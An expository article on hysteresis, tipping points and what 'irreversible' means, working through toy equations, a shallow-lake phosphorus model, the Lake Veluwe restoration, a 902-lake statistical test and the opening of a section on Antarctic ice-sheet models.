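# Hysteresis and tipping points as models of changes that are hard or impossible to undo

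## What hysteresis is, and what "irreversible" can mean

A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its history as well as on present conditions, so restoring the earlier conditions may not restore the earlier state. Iron is the standard physical example. It stays magnetised after the surrounding magnetic field is gone, and demagnetising it takes a field in the opposite direction. Ecologists used the idea to explain why some damaged lakes and woodlands did not recover when the pressure on them eased. Researchers have since applied it to ice sheets, markets, social conventions and laws. It is also relevant to a newer worry that governments might use AI systems to enforce their rules and become very hard to change.

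People often call such changes irreversible. They use the word both for a murky lake that would clear after years of expensive work and for the extinction of a species. That difference matters to anyone deciding what to do.

### A ball in two valleys

The usual picture is a ball in a landscape. *Key concepts* (Lenton, Abrams and colleagues, 2023), the terminology chapter of the Global Tipping Points report, shows two valleys separated by a hill, with the ball in the left one. Outside pressure makes the left valley shallower until it disappears and the ball rolls into the right one. When the pressure lifts, the left valley returns, but the ball stays in the right one. The chapter's everyday example is a person leaning back in a chair, who comes upright again after leaning slightly but falls to the floor and stays there after leaning too far, even though neither the chair nor gravity has changed.

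A short equation puts numbers on this. Let x be the state of the system and c a control, meaning a condition that someone can alter from outside, such as the phosphorus entering a lake or the votes behind a bill. Suppose the state changes at the rate

dx/dt = c + x − x³

This equation is a textbook example, not a model of any actual lake or parliament. The state stops changing where the right-hand side equals zero, which for c = 0 happens at x = −1, 0 and 1. The outer two points are stable, because a small push away from them dies out. The middle one, the hilltop, is unstable, because any push away from it grows. So the same conditions allow two lasting states, and a system that starts below 0 ends at −1, while one that starts above 0 ends at 1. Each of these ranges is a basin of attraction, the set of all starting points from which a system, left alone, ends in the same stable state.

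If x starts at −1 and c increases slowly from 0, x rises to about −0.58 by the time c reaches 0.385. The left valley then disappears, and x jumps to about 1.15. This value of c is the tipping threshold, the level of a control at which a system leaves its original state. Lowering c to 0.38 does not bring x back to the left valley, and neither does lowering it to 0, where x settles at 1. The right valley disappears and x drops back only when c reaches −0.385. This is the return threshold, the level to which the same control must come back before the original state returns. On a graph of resting states against c, the curve folds back on itself in an S shape, and the two folds mark the two thresholds.

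The return threshold of −0.385 may lie outside the control's feasible range, which is the set of levels that anyone can reach. A lake, for example, cannot receive less than zero phosphorus. If c were an inflow of that kind, it would stop at 0, above the return threshold, and no reduction in c would bring the old state back. According to Lenton and colleagues, the Greenland ice sheet is similar. Some warming would tip it into irreversible loss, and it would not regrow at that temperature or at the preindustrial one, but only if the planet cooled further.

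The folds come from feedback. In the toy equation the term x amplifies any departure from the hilltop and −x³ eventually stops it. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, describe the strength of a feedback by its loop gain g, the amount of further change that one unit of change produces after one trip around the loop:

Δx(t+1) = g × Δx(t)

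At g = 0.5 a disturbance halves on every round and soon fades, while at g = 1.2 it doubles in about four rounds. Most amplifying feedbacks have g below 1, so finding one in a system is not by itself evidence that the system can tip.

Real systems also have more than one control. Abrams and colleagues give the example of the Amazon rainforest, which might survive the loss of half its trees or collapse after losing a fifth, depending on temperature, rainfall, carbon dioxide and fire. A threshold given as a single number therefore holds only while the other conditions stay the same. Having several controls can help as well as hurt, since people who cannot change one control enough may be able to change another.

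The mathematics goes back to Henri Poincaré's work in the late nineteenth century on bifurcations, the points at which a small change in conditions makes a system behave in a qualitatively different way. Three ecological papers made it familiar. C. S. Holling's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973) supplied the notion of resilience, roughly the disturbance a system can absorb without passing into another state. Robert May's *Thresholds and breakpoints in ecosystems with a multiplicity of stable states* (1977) examined ecosystems with several stable states. According to *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024), the third paper, *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, 2001), made the folded curve and the ball in its valley standard drawings in ecology.

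So far the ball has moved only when someone moved the control, but random shocks can move it too. At c = 0.3, still short of the tipping threshold, the left valley exists, but the hill beside it is only a tenth as high as at c = 0, and a shock may push the ball over. A state that lasts a long time but that random disturbance will eventually end is called metastable. Water can stay liquid below 0 °C in this way until something sets off the freezing. Lenton and colleagues note that systems under both noise and steady pressure usually tip before they reach the threshold; a summer heatwave might tip the Greenland ice sheet. Unbounded noise would make both valleys metastable, and a tipped system would eventually return by chance, though the wait might be extremely long. An absorbing state, by contrast, is one that a system can enter but, under the rules of the model, never leave. A gambler with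 no money and no credit is in one, although in reality a friend who was not in the model might provide money.

### Four responses to removing a cause

| Response | Once the control is back at its old level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate return | The old state is back too | A kitchen scale when the weight comes off |
| Slow recovery | The state is moving back, but takes long to arrive | A cold stone house after the heating comes on |
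| Return only past a lower threshold | The new state holds until the control goes back further still | The Greenland ice sheet, as described above |
| No return | The new state holds, and no reachable level of the control ends it | A burnt letter |

Slow recovery is easy to mistake for hysteresis because in both cases the damage is still there years after the cause has been removed. Holding the control steady and continuing to watch can tell them apart. Under slow recovery the state keeps drifting towards the old one, while under hysteresis it settles somewhere else. Buhr and colleagues quote a 2022 climate study by Kim and others that makes the same distinction. A climate variable that has not returned to its earlier level when carbon dioxide has may still do so later, so a gap between the outward and return paths does not prove that the change is permanent.

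The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has used two definitions of "irreversible", and neither considers whether a system is already recovering. The glossary of its fifth assessment compared the time a system needs to recover with the time it took to reach the disturbed state. The glossary of its sixth compared recovery time with "the time scale of interest". Suppose a forest burns in a week and regrows in eighty years. Read literally, the older definition makes the damage irreversible, because eighty years is far longer than a week. Under the newer definition, the damage is reversible for someone who thinks in centuries and irreversible for someone with a ten-year plan.

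Ecologists sometimes draw "no return", the last row of the table, as an extreme form of hysteresis, with the return threshold off the edge of the graph. That fits the phosphorus case, where one control can't be adjusted far enough to reverse the change but another might still work. It doesn't fit the burnt letter, because there is no control to adjust.

### Disputes over the term "tipping point"

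Lenton and colleagues define a tipping point as the point where change in part of a system "becomes self-perpetuating beyond a threshold" and leads to substantial, widespread, frequently abrupt and often irreversible effects. They chose "frequently" and "often" deliberately, and say the definition includes tipping points that are not abrupt or are reversible. They also treat a tipping point as a feature of a system, not an event, so an election or a treaty is never one, though it may be involved in crossing one.

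Other researchers include irreversibility in the definition. A 2018 review by Manjana Milkoreit and colleagues listed it, or at least limited reversibility, as one of four necessary conditions for a tipping point. In 2026 Abrams and colleagues, a team that again included Lenton, moved back toward this view. They require self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence, and if any of these is weak or absent, they call the change only an important transition.

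Their definition of persistence requires only that the system not return by itself, so outsiders may bring it back. A collapsed power grid qualifies because it stays down until engineers repair it. On their account, a group's move to a new messaging platform may also qualify, even though the members could reverse it by agreeing to leave together. A blackout that engineers fix in an afternoon can therefore count as tipping, though hardly anyone would call it irreversible.

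A change can also become hard to undo without passing a tipping point. In lock-in, a social or technical arrangement persists because leaving it has become very hard or impossible. Abrams and colleagues identify lock-in in the spread of smartphones, which in their view never showed a sharp threshold.

This argument matters little to anyone who wants to undo a change. Evidence of where a system leaves its original state does not establish where it returns, or whether it does, so the return needs its own evidence. That evidence can be hard to get. Buhr and colleagues quote Rosier and others (2021), who point out that without prior knowledge of a system, one can generally diagnose a tipping point only by reversing the pressure and looking for hysteresis. Researchers can run that test on an ice sheet only in a computer model.

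### Practical and strict irreversibility

A definition of "irreversible" that covers every change or none is no use to a policy-maker, so Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, require a definition to avoid both results. Taken literally, the word covers everything. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, imagines a couple who holiday in Greece one July and so lose for good the chance to spend that July any other way. One can also argue that nothing is irreversible, because enough time, energy and money would undo the effects of any change.

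Two narrower senses of "irreversible" are more useful. A change is practically irreversible when it could be undone, but only with more money, time or cooperation than the people concerned can muster. It is strictly irreversible when no possible action would restore the earlier state.

Sunstein borrows an example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in which the authorities must decide whether to open a virgin redwood forest to clear-cut logging. Arrow and Fisher treat the destruction as effectively irreversible, but that depends on what is supposed to come back. Tree cover could return within decades, which is slow recovery. A forest of thousand-year-old trees would take a thousand years to regrow, and no government can promise to leave the land alone for that long, so that loss is practically irreversible. The loss of the particular trees that stood there is strictly irreversible.

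The word "irreversible" is therefore incomplete unless the writer specifies what state would be restored, who would restore it, what controls they could use, how much money or effort they would spend, and by what date. Researchers seldom specify all of this. Buhr and colleagues read 996 articles on human-caused environmental change and found 91 in which reversibility or irreversibility mattered to the argument. Of those 91, 74.7% gave no definition, and 18.7% left the timescale out or unclear. The reviewers distinguish a relative sense, tied to human timescales, from a categorical one, in which no reversal is possible. This is close to the distinction between practical and strict irreversibility, although they class heavy water pollution as categorical, alongside extinction, and people sometimes clean up polluted water.

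Theorists disagree about whether irreversibility comes in degrees. Sunstein suspects that it lies on a continuum, where the useful question is usually how much it would cost to reverse an effect and rarely whether anyone can. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, also describes degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, but treats irreversibility as an absolute at the far end. Verbruggen's scale seems better, because cost ranks the practical cases well enough but stops being meaningful when no amount of spending could reverse the effect. Sunstein concedes that restoration is sometimes "literally impossible".

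They also disagree about which state has to be restored. Verbruggen defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore the *functional performance* of a system. Pols and Romijn object that this overlooks things people value for themselves. If the Eiffel Tower fell and Paris built another, visitors would have their view back, but something would still be missing. If another large herbivore took over the Javan rhinoceros's role in its forest, the rhinoceros would still be extinct. The objection is fair against a definition based on function alone, though Verbruggen allows that substitutability depends on how much weight people give to function relative to strict identity. Sunstein makes a similar point about law, where one of his two conceptions of irreversible harm is the loss of something qualitatively distinctive, which money does not replace even if people would accept a price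 for it.

Whether a change counts as irreversible depends on how complete the restoration must be. Eckerström Liedholm, in *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, gives the example of wheat flour spilled on a floor. Most of it is easy to clean up, but the last particle is almost impossible to find, so if reversing a spill meant recovering every particle, nearly every spill would count as irreversible.

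Pols and Romijn hold that a change is only ever irreversible *for* some party. By their definition, the effects must be likely to last for that party's lifetime or longer, the party must be unable to acquire the means of undoing them, and the change must either destroy something the party has reason to think irreplaceable or create something that has no equivalent. A new law can be irreversible for a citizen but not for the government that passed it. When Tanzania leased land to foreign investors for 99 years, the change may have been reversible for the country but was certainly not for the smallholders who farmed there. Pols and Romijn call a change universally irreversible if all of humanity together could not undo it, and they put the melting of the Greenland ice sheet in this class. They also say that unlimited time and resources would reverse the melting, so in the terms above it is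 an extreme case of practical irreversibility rather than a strict one.

Courts can give slow recovery and permanent loss the same label. In a 1987 case about oil exploration in Alaska, which Sunstein discusses, the US Supreme Court said that environmental injury is often "permanent or at least of long duration, i.e., irreparable". A court deciding whether to halt a project may have good reason to treat the two alike, since the plaintiffs will not live to see a slow recovery completed. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, allows for this by counting a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state or when what can be done is not enough.

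One dispute is about whether "irreversible" only describes a change or also condemns it. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and asked whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. Buhr and colleagues conclude that environmental researchers now use the term both to describe a change and to warn against it. But irreversibility alone does not justify a warning. As Sunstein remarks, losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible and calls for no special precautions.

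Under his other conception of irreversible harm, the reason for caution is what economists call option value. When the size of a loss is uncertain and knowledge is likely to improve, it is worth giving something up now to keep the choice open. But the argument can apply on both sides of a decision. Cutting emissions preserves the option of a cooler climate but also commits money that can't be recovered, which economists call a sunk cost. American appeal courts faced the same difficulty. They were inclined to presume that environmental harm was irreparable and to halt projects on that ground, but they made an exception where the halt would itself do lasting damage. For example, closing a logging road would have kept crews from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through the national forests.

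## Shallow lakes that turn from clear to turbid

Ecologists cite shallow lakes more often than any other ecosystem as an example of hysteresis. Many of these lakes turned from clear to murky in the twentieth century, as fertiliser from farmland and waste water from towns carried phosphorus into them. Phosphorus feeds phytoplankton, the microscopic algae and bacteria that drift in the water and colour it green. When governments later cut the flow of phosphorus, some lakes cleared and others stayed murky for many years. One explanation is that a lake with a moderate supply of phosphorus can remain either clear or murky, depending on its history. Other ecologists think the murky lakes are only slow to recover.

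### How each state maintains itself

Rooted plants cover much of the bottom of a clear shallow lake. These plants hold the sediment in place, help floating particles settle, take up nutrients that phytoplankton would otherwise use, and shelter zooplankton from fish, according to Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*. Zooplankton are tiny animals, such as water fleas, that graze on phytoplankton. Together, these effects keep the water clear, which lets in the light that the plants need.

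Feedbacks also maintain the murky state. Phytoplankton shade the bottom until the plants die, and the water fleas that sheltered among them become scarce. Wind then stirs up the bare sediment, and so do bream, which dig through it for food. Some phytoplankton also grow well in the shade they create. *Planktothrix*, a thread-shaped cyanobacterium that took over many Dutch lakes, needs little light, casts a lot of shade, and is hard for water fleas to eat.

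Phosphorus that has built up in the sediment drives another feedback. When phytoplankton die and sink, their decay uses up the oxygen near the bottom, and sediment without oxygen releases phosphorus, which feeds more phytoplankton. Hessen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Lake ecosystem tipping points and climate feedbacks*, give this process, known as internal loading, a key role in hysteresis and expect warming to strengthen it.

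Both camps accept that these feedbacks exist but disagree about whether the feedbacks are strong enough to keep a lake clear or turbid indefinitely while the phosphorus supply changes.

### The lake equation

Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, took a simple model from the ecological literature:

dP/dt = L − sP + rP²/(P² + m²)

P is the amount of phosphorus in the algae and L is the inflow of phosphorus from the surrounding land. The lake loses phosphorus at the rate sP as some of it sinks, flows out or passes into other living things. The last term, internal loading, never exceeds r and equals half of r when P equals m.

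Measuring phosphorus in units of m, inflow in units of r and time in units of m/r leaves only two constants:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(x² + 1)

Here x = P/m, a = L/r and b = sm/r. Farmers and sewage works determine a. The constant b is the loss rate relative to the strength of internal loading, so it is high in a lake that flushes quickly or has sediment that releases little phosphorus.

Losses grow linearly with x, but recycling from the sediment is negligible in a clean lake, grows fast at moderate phosphorus levels and then levels off. It adds about 0.01 at x = 0.1 and 0.5 at x = 1, and it never adds more than 1.

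### Three regimes

The lake is at rest when inflow and recycling together equal losses, which means

a = bx − x²/(x² + 1)

The right-hand side is the inflow that would hold the lake at a given x. If it always rises with x, every inflow has exactly one resting state, so restoring the old inflow returns the lake to its old state. If it rises, falls and rises again, some inflows have two stable resting states with an unstable one between them. The inflow at the top of the first rise is the tipping threshold, and the inflow at the bottom of the dip is the return threshold.

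To find out which happens, take the slope of the right-hand side:

b − 2x/(x² + 1)²

The subtracted term is the increase in recycling per extra unit of phosphorus. It peaks at x = 1/√3, or about 0.58, where it equals 3√3/8, or about 0.65. If b is at least 3√3/8, the slope is never negative and every change can be reversed. If b is smaller, then over some range of x an extra unit of phosphorus increases recycling by more than it increases losses, and the lake shows hysteresis.

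That still leaves the question of whether the return threshold is within reach. A murky lake stays murky with no inflow at all if recycling alone can cover its losses, which requires

bx = x²/(x² + 1), or b = x/(x² + 1)

for some x above zero. The fraction x/(x² + 1) is never larger than 1/2, a value it reaches at x = 1. For b between 1/2 and 3√3/8, then, a low enough inflow brings the clear lake back. For b of 1/2 or less, no cut in inflow does, because the return threshold is zero or negative and the inflow cannot go below zero.

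Mäler and his co-authors worked with b = 0.6. As the inflow a slowly rises in a clean lake, x climbs to about 0.41 and then, at a = 0.1021, jumps to about 1.02. Reducing a to 0.10 leaves the lake murky. The lake clears only when a falls to 0.0898, about 12% below the level at which it turned murky, and x then drops from about 0.79 to 0.24.

At an inflow of 0.1, the resting states are 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The middle one separates the basins of attraction of the other two. A flood that washed in enough phosphorus to push x from 1/3 to just over 1/2 would turn the lake murky, even if the inflow returned to 0.1 immediately afterwards.

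At b = 1/2 the lake flips at about 0.067 and the return threshold is exactly zero. If all inflow stops, x falls to 1, where the lake loses 0.5 and recycles 0.5, and it stays there unless something removes a little more phosphorus. Solving the equation for other values of b shows how quickly the way back gets longer:

| b | Lake turns murky at a = | Lake clears at a = | Cut needed below the tipping threshold |
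|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | no jump | no jump | none |
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 12% |
| 0.55 | 0.083 | 0.047 | 43% |
| 0.50 | 0.067 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.45 | 0.054 | −0.053 | impossible |

Lowering b from 0.6 to 0.5 turns a change that is fairly easy to reverse into one that is irreversible. This sensitivity makes it hard to use the model to predict what a particular lake will do, because, as Mäler and colleagues note, estimates of the parameters vary considerably from lake to lake.

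A lake without hysteresis can also change abruptly. At b = 0.66, just above the limit, each inflow has only one resting state, but around x = 0.58 a small increase in inflow raises phosphorus more than sixty times as much as it would in a clean lake. Someone sampling the water once a year might mistake this for a flip, but phosphorus would return to its old level if the inflow did.

### "Irreversible" lakes that can recover

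Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, sorted murky lakes into three classes. Reversible lakes recover at once, in proportion to the cut in phosphorus. Hysteretic lakes recover only if the cut is extreme and kept up for a time. Irreversible lakes do not recover through cuts in phosphorus alone.

Because of the word "alone", the label does not mean strict irreversibility. Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999), in *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, keep the same qualification and add that such lakes also need other interventions.

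The other control in the equation is b, which people can change by adding or removing fish. For example, adding predatory fish reduces the number of small fish that eat water fleas, so more water fleas survive to graze on the phytoplankton. Lake managers call this biomanipulation.

Suppose a lake has b = 0.5, an inflow of 0.06, and a murky state at x ≈ 1.5. No cut in inflow would clear it. If managers raise b to 0.6 for some years, the murky resting state disappears and x falls to about 0.13. They can then let b return to 0.5, and the lake will stay clear, with x at about 0.19, because an inflow of 0.06 is below the tipping threshold of 0.067. With an inflow of 0.08, the lake would also clear during the treatment, but it would turn murky again afterwards. A temporary treatment can therefore have a permanent effect, provided the inflow is low enough for the lake to stay clear without it.

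Lakes can also be hard to restore for reasons unrelated to hysteresis. Overfertilised soils keep leaking phosphorus long after farmers stop adding it. In *Eutrophication of aquatic ecosystems*, Carpenter suggests that in farming regions this may do more to keep lakes murky than phosphorus from the sediment, and he calls the condition irreversible without substantial changes in soil management. In the model, this means that the phosphorus input, *a*, falls slowly, which people living beside the lake could not distinguish from hysteresis.

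The need for cooperation is a further obstacle. In Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw's economic analysis, each community around a lake gains from farming that pollutes it and loses from dirty water. With the weights used in the analysis, the best total inflow for the communities together is 0.1, only 2% below the level at which the lake flips. If two communities each choose their own pollution, there are two outcomes in which neither would gain by changing its choice alone. The lake is clear in one, with a total inflow of 0.1012, and turbid in the other, with a total inflow of 0.2108 and x at 1.51.

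To clear the lake, the communities have to cut their combined inflow by more than half, to 0.0898, and wait until the water is clear before raising it again to 0.1. Neither community can do this alone, because even if one stopped polluting altogether, the other's share of 0.1054 would keep the lake murky. The change is therefore irreversible in practice, even though the lake is physically recoverable at b = 0.6.

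Carpenter, Brock and Hanson modelled lakes whose pollution rules change over time. In one simulation, an elected board sets the phosphorus target while phosphorus slowly builds up in the sediment and brings the lake closer to its tipping point. Voters favour strict board members after an algae outbreak and more lenient ones as they forget it, and eventually a large random inflow arrives when the lake is vulnerable. Changing the election rules changed how often outbreaks occurred but did not prevent them. The researchers describe these models as metaphors rather than forecasts, so the result illustrates a risk but does not estimate its size.

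### Lake Veluwe

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, formed in 1957 during land reclamation, is one of the best-documented real cases. It covers 3,050 hectares and averages 1.5 metres deep. Ibelings and colleagues analysed more than thirty years of its monitoring data.

At first the bottom was visible throughout the lake, even in summer, and had meadows of stoneworts, large algae that grow like underwater plants. Sewage and farm streams then raised the phosphorus level, and by 1969 the summer average had passed 0.20 milligrams per litre. The stoneworts vanished soon afterwards, and *Planktothrix* bloomed all year round. In 1979 the authorities cut the phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1, and began flushing the lake in winter with cleaner water. The concentrations of phosphorus and of chlorophyll, the green pigment that researchers use to measure phytoplankton,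 soon fell to about a quarter of their peaks, but the water stayed murky.

The first stoneworts came back around 1990, in the shallowest parts, when phosphorus had dropped below 0.10 milligrams per litre. For some years the water was clear above them and murky elsewhere. Between 1993 and 1998, commercial fishers removed about 30 kilograms of bream per hectare each year, which cut the stock from 120 kilograms per hectare to 40. The stoneworts spread into deeper water. Zebra mussels, which filter particles out of the water, also returned, and from 1996 the whole lake was clear. Dredging and record rainfall clouded it in 2002, but it cleared again the following year.

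This looks like hysteresis, with the plants disappearing at one level of phosphorus and returning at half of it, but the recycling term in the lake equation does not explain it. Ibelings and colleagues found that phosphorus from the sediment played only a small part, because flushing and the local hydrology limited it. The lake stayed murky mainly because wind and bream kept sediment in suspension.

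The values 0.20 and 0.10 are concentrations in the water, which depend partly on processes within the lake. They are not the equation's two thresholds, which are values of the inflow a.

Ibelings and colleagues acknowledge that field data alone could not demonstrate cause and effect, because too much changed at once. Several severe winters in the mid-1980s helped end the dominance of *Planktothrix*, and the flushing and fishing accompanied the cut in phosphorus. Nitrogen fell too. A survey of shallow Danish lakes had found dense plant cover only where nitrogen was below 2 milligrams per litre. In Lake Veluwe it was above 6 in 1977 and fell below about 1.2 in 1996 and 1997, when the stoneworts were spreading fastest. If nitrogen had been holding the plants back, then part of the gap between 0.20 and 0.10 is due to nitrogen rather than hysteresis. Ibelings and colleagues consider this possible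 but could not confirm it.

There was no comparable untreated lake, so researchers who studied Lake Veluwe cannot be sure what would have happened without the bream fishing. They think dense bream would have hindered the stoneworts in the deepest parts. The stoneworts may also have needed time, because they spread from a store of spores and fragments in the sediment that takes years to build up. In that case, part of the delay would be slow recovery rather than hysteresis.

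The early data are also weaker than the later data. Nobody measured the plants before 1969, so the researchers estimated their cover from counts of the birds that eat them. They estimated the 1967 phosphorus level, 0.17 milligrams per litre, from another chemical measurement. By these estimates, plant cover had fallen from 60% of the lake in the early 1960s to 10% in 1967 and 1968, so much of the loss came before phosphorus reached 0.20 milligrams per litre. The plants still disappeared at a higher phosphorus level than the one at which they returned, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

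### A test on 902 lakes

One lake cannot show whether shallow lakes in general have two states, so Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, examined 902 lakes, 780 in Denmark and 122 in the north-eastern United States, all with a mean depth of less than 3 metres. If shallow lakes have two states, lakes with similar nutrient levels should fall into a clear group and a murky group. A single summer is a poor guide to this because the weather and fish stock change from year to year, so the researchers compared single summers with averages over up to five years. Averaging should pull two real groups further apart, but if there is only one relationship between nutrients and phytoplankton, it should move the lakes closer to a single line. The researchers checked this on simulated lakes with and without two states, then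 ran three tests on the real ones.

They first measured how much of the variation in chlorophyll a straight-line model based on nutrients could explain. For the 99 lakes with suitable five-year records, phosphorus explained about 70% of the variation in single summers and 83% in five-year averages. With nitrogen included, the figures were 71% and 84%. Averaging did not improve the fit in this way for the simulated lakes with two states. If there were two groups of lakes, the model's errors should form two humps, but they formed only one. The distribution of chlorophyll itself also had one hump, however many years they averaged. They concluded that the theory of alternative stable states "does not stand the test of time".

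In the 99 lakes with long records, averaging raised the share of variation explained by phosphorus from 70% to 83%. Across all 902 lakes, phosphorus explained about 44% of the variation in single summers, but most of the difference between 44% and 83% comes from comparing different sets of lakes.

Davidson and colleagues accept that plants and phytoplankton each improve their own conditions, but argue that these effects even out over several years and that nutrients determine the lake's state in the long run. Where managers removed fish without also reducing nutrients, the water typically became murky again within five to ten years. Fish and plants can also take 10 to 15 years to respond to a change in nutrients, since fish live long and seeds and sediment preserve past conditions. If they are right, a delay like Lake Veluwe's would be a slow recovery. In a conference talk, Davidson and Sayer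 also presented sediment records from three lakes, where decades of gradual biological change preceded the loss of the plants.

This is the strongest evidence so far against the theory, but it is incomplete because the tests measured chlorophyll. In Lake Veluwe, chlorophyll fell promptly with phosphorus, while the plants, mussels and suspended sediment responded later. Researchers could therefore find nothing unusual in a chlorophyll survey of a lake whose plants had been missing for a decade.

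A second gap is that the study plotted chlorophyll against nutrients in the water instead of the inflow, which is the control. In the lake equation, a flip raises the phosphorus in the water and the phytoplankton together, because the sediment is supplying both. A lake that had flipped would then move up the same straight line as every other lake, and neither the fit of the model nor its errors would show the flip. It might show up as two humps in the distribution of chlorophyll, but differences in a and b between lakes would blur them.

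The main simulation also made the two states easy to find. At 1 milligram of nitrogen per litre, the average chlorophyll level was 40 micrograms per litre in one state and 170 in the other. Both states existed along the whole range of nutrients, although in theory they should coexist only in the middle. Davidson and colleagues repeated the analysis on lakes with moderate nutrients and found largely the same pattern, but only 27 of those lakes had five-year averages. They also simulated lakes that occasionally entered a second, unstable state, and the results looked most like those for lakes with one state.

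The failure of fish removal is ambiguous for a different reason. In the worked example with an inflow of 0.08, a lake with two possible states also turned murky again after the treatment ended, because its inflow was above the tipping threshold. Relapse counts against the theory only in lakes where the clear state should have lasted, and identifying those lakes requires a good estimate of the threshold.

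The study makes it hard to argue that temperate shallow lakes in general fall into two groups by their phytoplankton. A lake manager in Denmark can probably expect phytoplankton to rise and fall with nutrients over several years. It is still unknown whether, in some lakes, plants return only after nutrients fall much further.

### How often ecologists find thresholds

Other broad surveys have also found little evidence of tipping points. A 2015 review by Samantha Capon and others examined 135 reported regime shifts, or lasting changes from one ecosystem state to another, in fresh water. According to Davidson and colleagues, very few met strict criteria for a regime shift. In 2020 Helmut Hillebrand and others combined 36 meta-analyses that extended beyond fresh water. These covered 4,601 field experiments, according to iDiv (2020), a German biodiversity research centre. Hillebrand and others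 could rarely detect a level of pressure beyond which responses became unusually strong. Responses mostly grew larger and more variable as the pressure increased.

Hillebrand's team also ran simulations with a built-in threshold. Moderate statistical noise was enough to make it undetectable, according to the University of Oldenburg. That weakens the case against thresholds, because a method that misses known thresholds cannot show that nature lacks them. The team argued that regulators should not build rules around a threshold if scientists cannot measure how close an ecosystem is to it, and that talk of a "safe operating space" wrongly suggests that small pressures do no harm.

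Steven Lade and others disputed this in *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces* (2021). They thought the results were consistent with many ecosystems having thresholds, and that knowing about the risk was useful even without an exact figure. Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2021) extended the dispute to how governments use such figures, replying that setting tolerable limits is itself a problem because of political power relations and the temptation to go right up to the maximum.

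The claim about lakes has drawn less direct debate. Hessen and colleagues mention the challenges from Hillebrand and Davidson in one sentence but still treat shallow lakes as systems that tip, citing other studies that report tipping. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, still describes shallow lakes as the canonical example. It cites a sediment record of a lake that flickered between clear and murky for years before it stayed murky, whereas Davidson and Sayer's three lakes declined gradually. Graeber, McCarthy and colleagues, including Davidson, have continued the work on nutrients and phytoplankton in *Consistent stoichiometric long-term relationships between nutrients and chlorophyll-a across shallow lakes* (2024).

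Part of the disagreement comes from how much evidence each side requires. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes* sets out five conditions for concluding that a lake has undergone a critical transition, meaning a jump between alternative states. The change must be abrupt and driven by amplifying feedback, the control variable must have changed only gradually, the measurements must cluster around two values, and the return to the original state must show hysteresis.

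Many reports meet only some of these five conditions. *Abrupt changes in algal biomass of thousands of US lakes* found abrupt changes in 66% of 24,452 lakes, but that count includes temporary changes, and abruptness is only one of the conditions. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* classified the changes in nine lakes with long records and found that many accepted regime shifts were not critical transitions.

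Experiments avoid some problems of field data because the researchers choose what to change. Stephen Carpenter and others gradually added predatory fish to a Wisconsin lake until its food web shifted. As the 2026 review describes, they saw growing fluctuations before the shift, which the theory predicts. This is good evidence that a lake can tip, but they changed the fish, not the phosphorus, and did not establish a return threshold for either. *Foundation species stabilize an alternative eutrophic state in nutrient-disturbed ponds* reports an alternative nutrient-rich state in artificial ponds, which are much smaller and simpler than lakes.

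A more direct test would use a group of similar lakes with moderate inflows. Researchers would remove the fish from half of them once, hold the phosphorus inflow steady in all of them, and measure plants and water clarity for well over a decade. If the treated lakes stayed clear while the others stayed murky, Davidson and colleagues would have trouble explaining it. The defenders of two states would have trouble explaining the result if the treated and untreated lakes became alike again. Until someone does this, both sides have reason to recommend cutting phosphorus, but they differ on whether it is also worth paying fishers to remove the bream.

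## The Antarctic ice sheet and the cost of cooling back

Researchers cannot experiment on Antarctica as they can on a lake, so they use computer models to simulate warming the continent until the ice is gone and then cooling it again. The ice comes back in these models, but in West Antarctica it does so only in a climate colder than the one before industrialisation, and regrowth takes thousands of years.

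The Antarctic ice sheet holds enough water to raise global sea level by about 58 metres. Most of that ice is in East Antarctica. The West Antarctic ice sheet is much smaller, but most of it rests on rock below sea level, which makes it easier to destabilise. The control parameter in these experiments is the global average temperature relative to pre-industrial times, now about +1.3 °C.

### Why lost ice is hard to replace

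One feedback comes from the height of the ice. Over Antarctica, air cools by about 8 °C per kilometre of altitude. If melting lowers the surface by 500 metres, the air there is about 4 °C warmer, and the ice melts faster. The same effect hinders regrowth, because once the ice has gone, new snow has to survive on bare rock far below the old surface, where the air is warmer.

The other feedback affects ice that rests on the seabed. This ice flows outward to the grounding line, where it lifts off the seabed and begins to float. The thicker the ice at that line, the faster it flows out. Under much of West Antarctica the seabed slopes down towards the interior, so a grounding line that retreats inland moves into deeper water and thicker ice. More ice then flows out, and the line retreats further, until it reaches a place where the seabed rises again. Glaciologists call this the marine ice sheet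 instability. Floating ice shelves can stop it by holding back the ice behind them.

Other processes counteract the ice loss. Warmer air brings more snow, and the bedrock slowly rises as the ice on it gets lighter, which makes the water at the grounding line shallower.

### Warming and cooling over 100,000 years

Garbe, Albrecht and colleagues (2020), in *The hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet*, warmed a simulated Antarctica by 1 °C every 10,000 years until almost no ice was left, then cooled it at the same rate. They changed the temperature this slowly because ice takes so long to respond that, with faster warming, the amount of ice at any given temperature would mostly reflect the delay.

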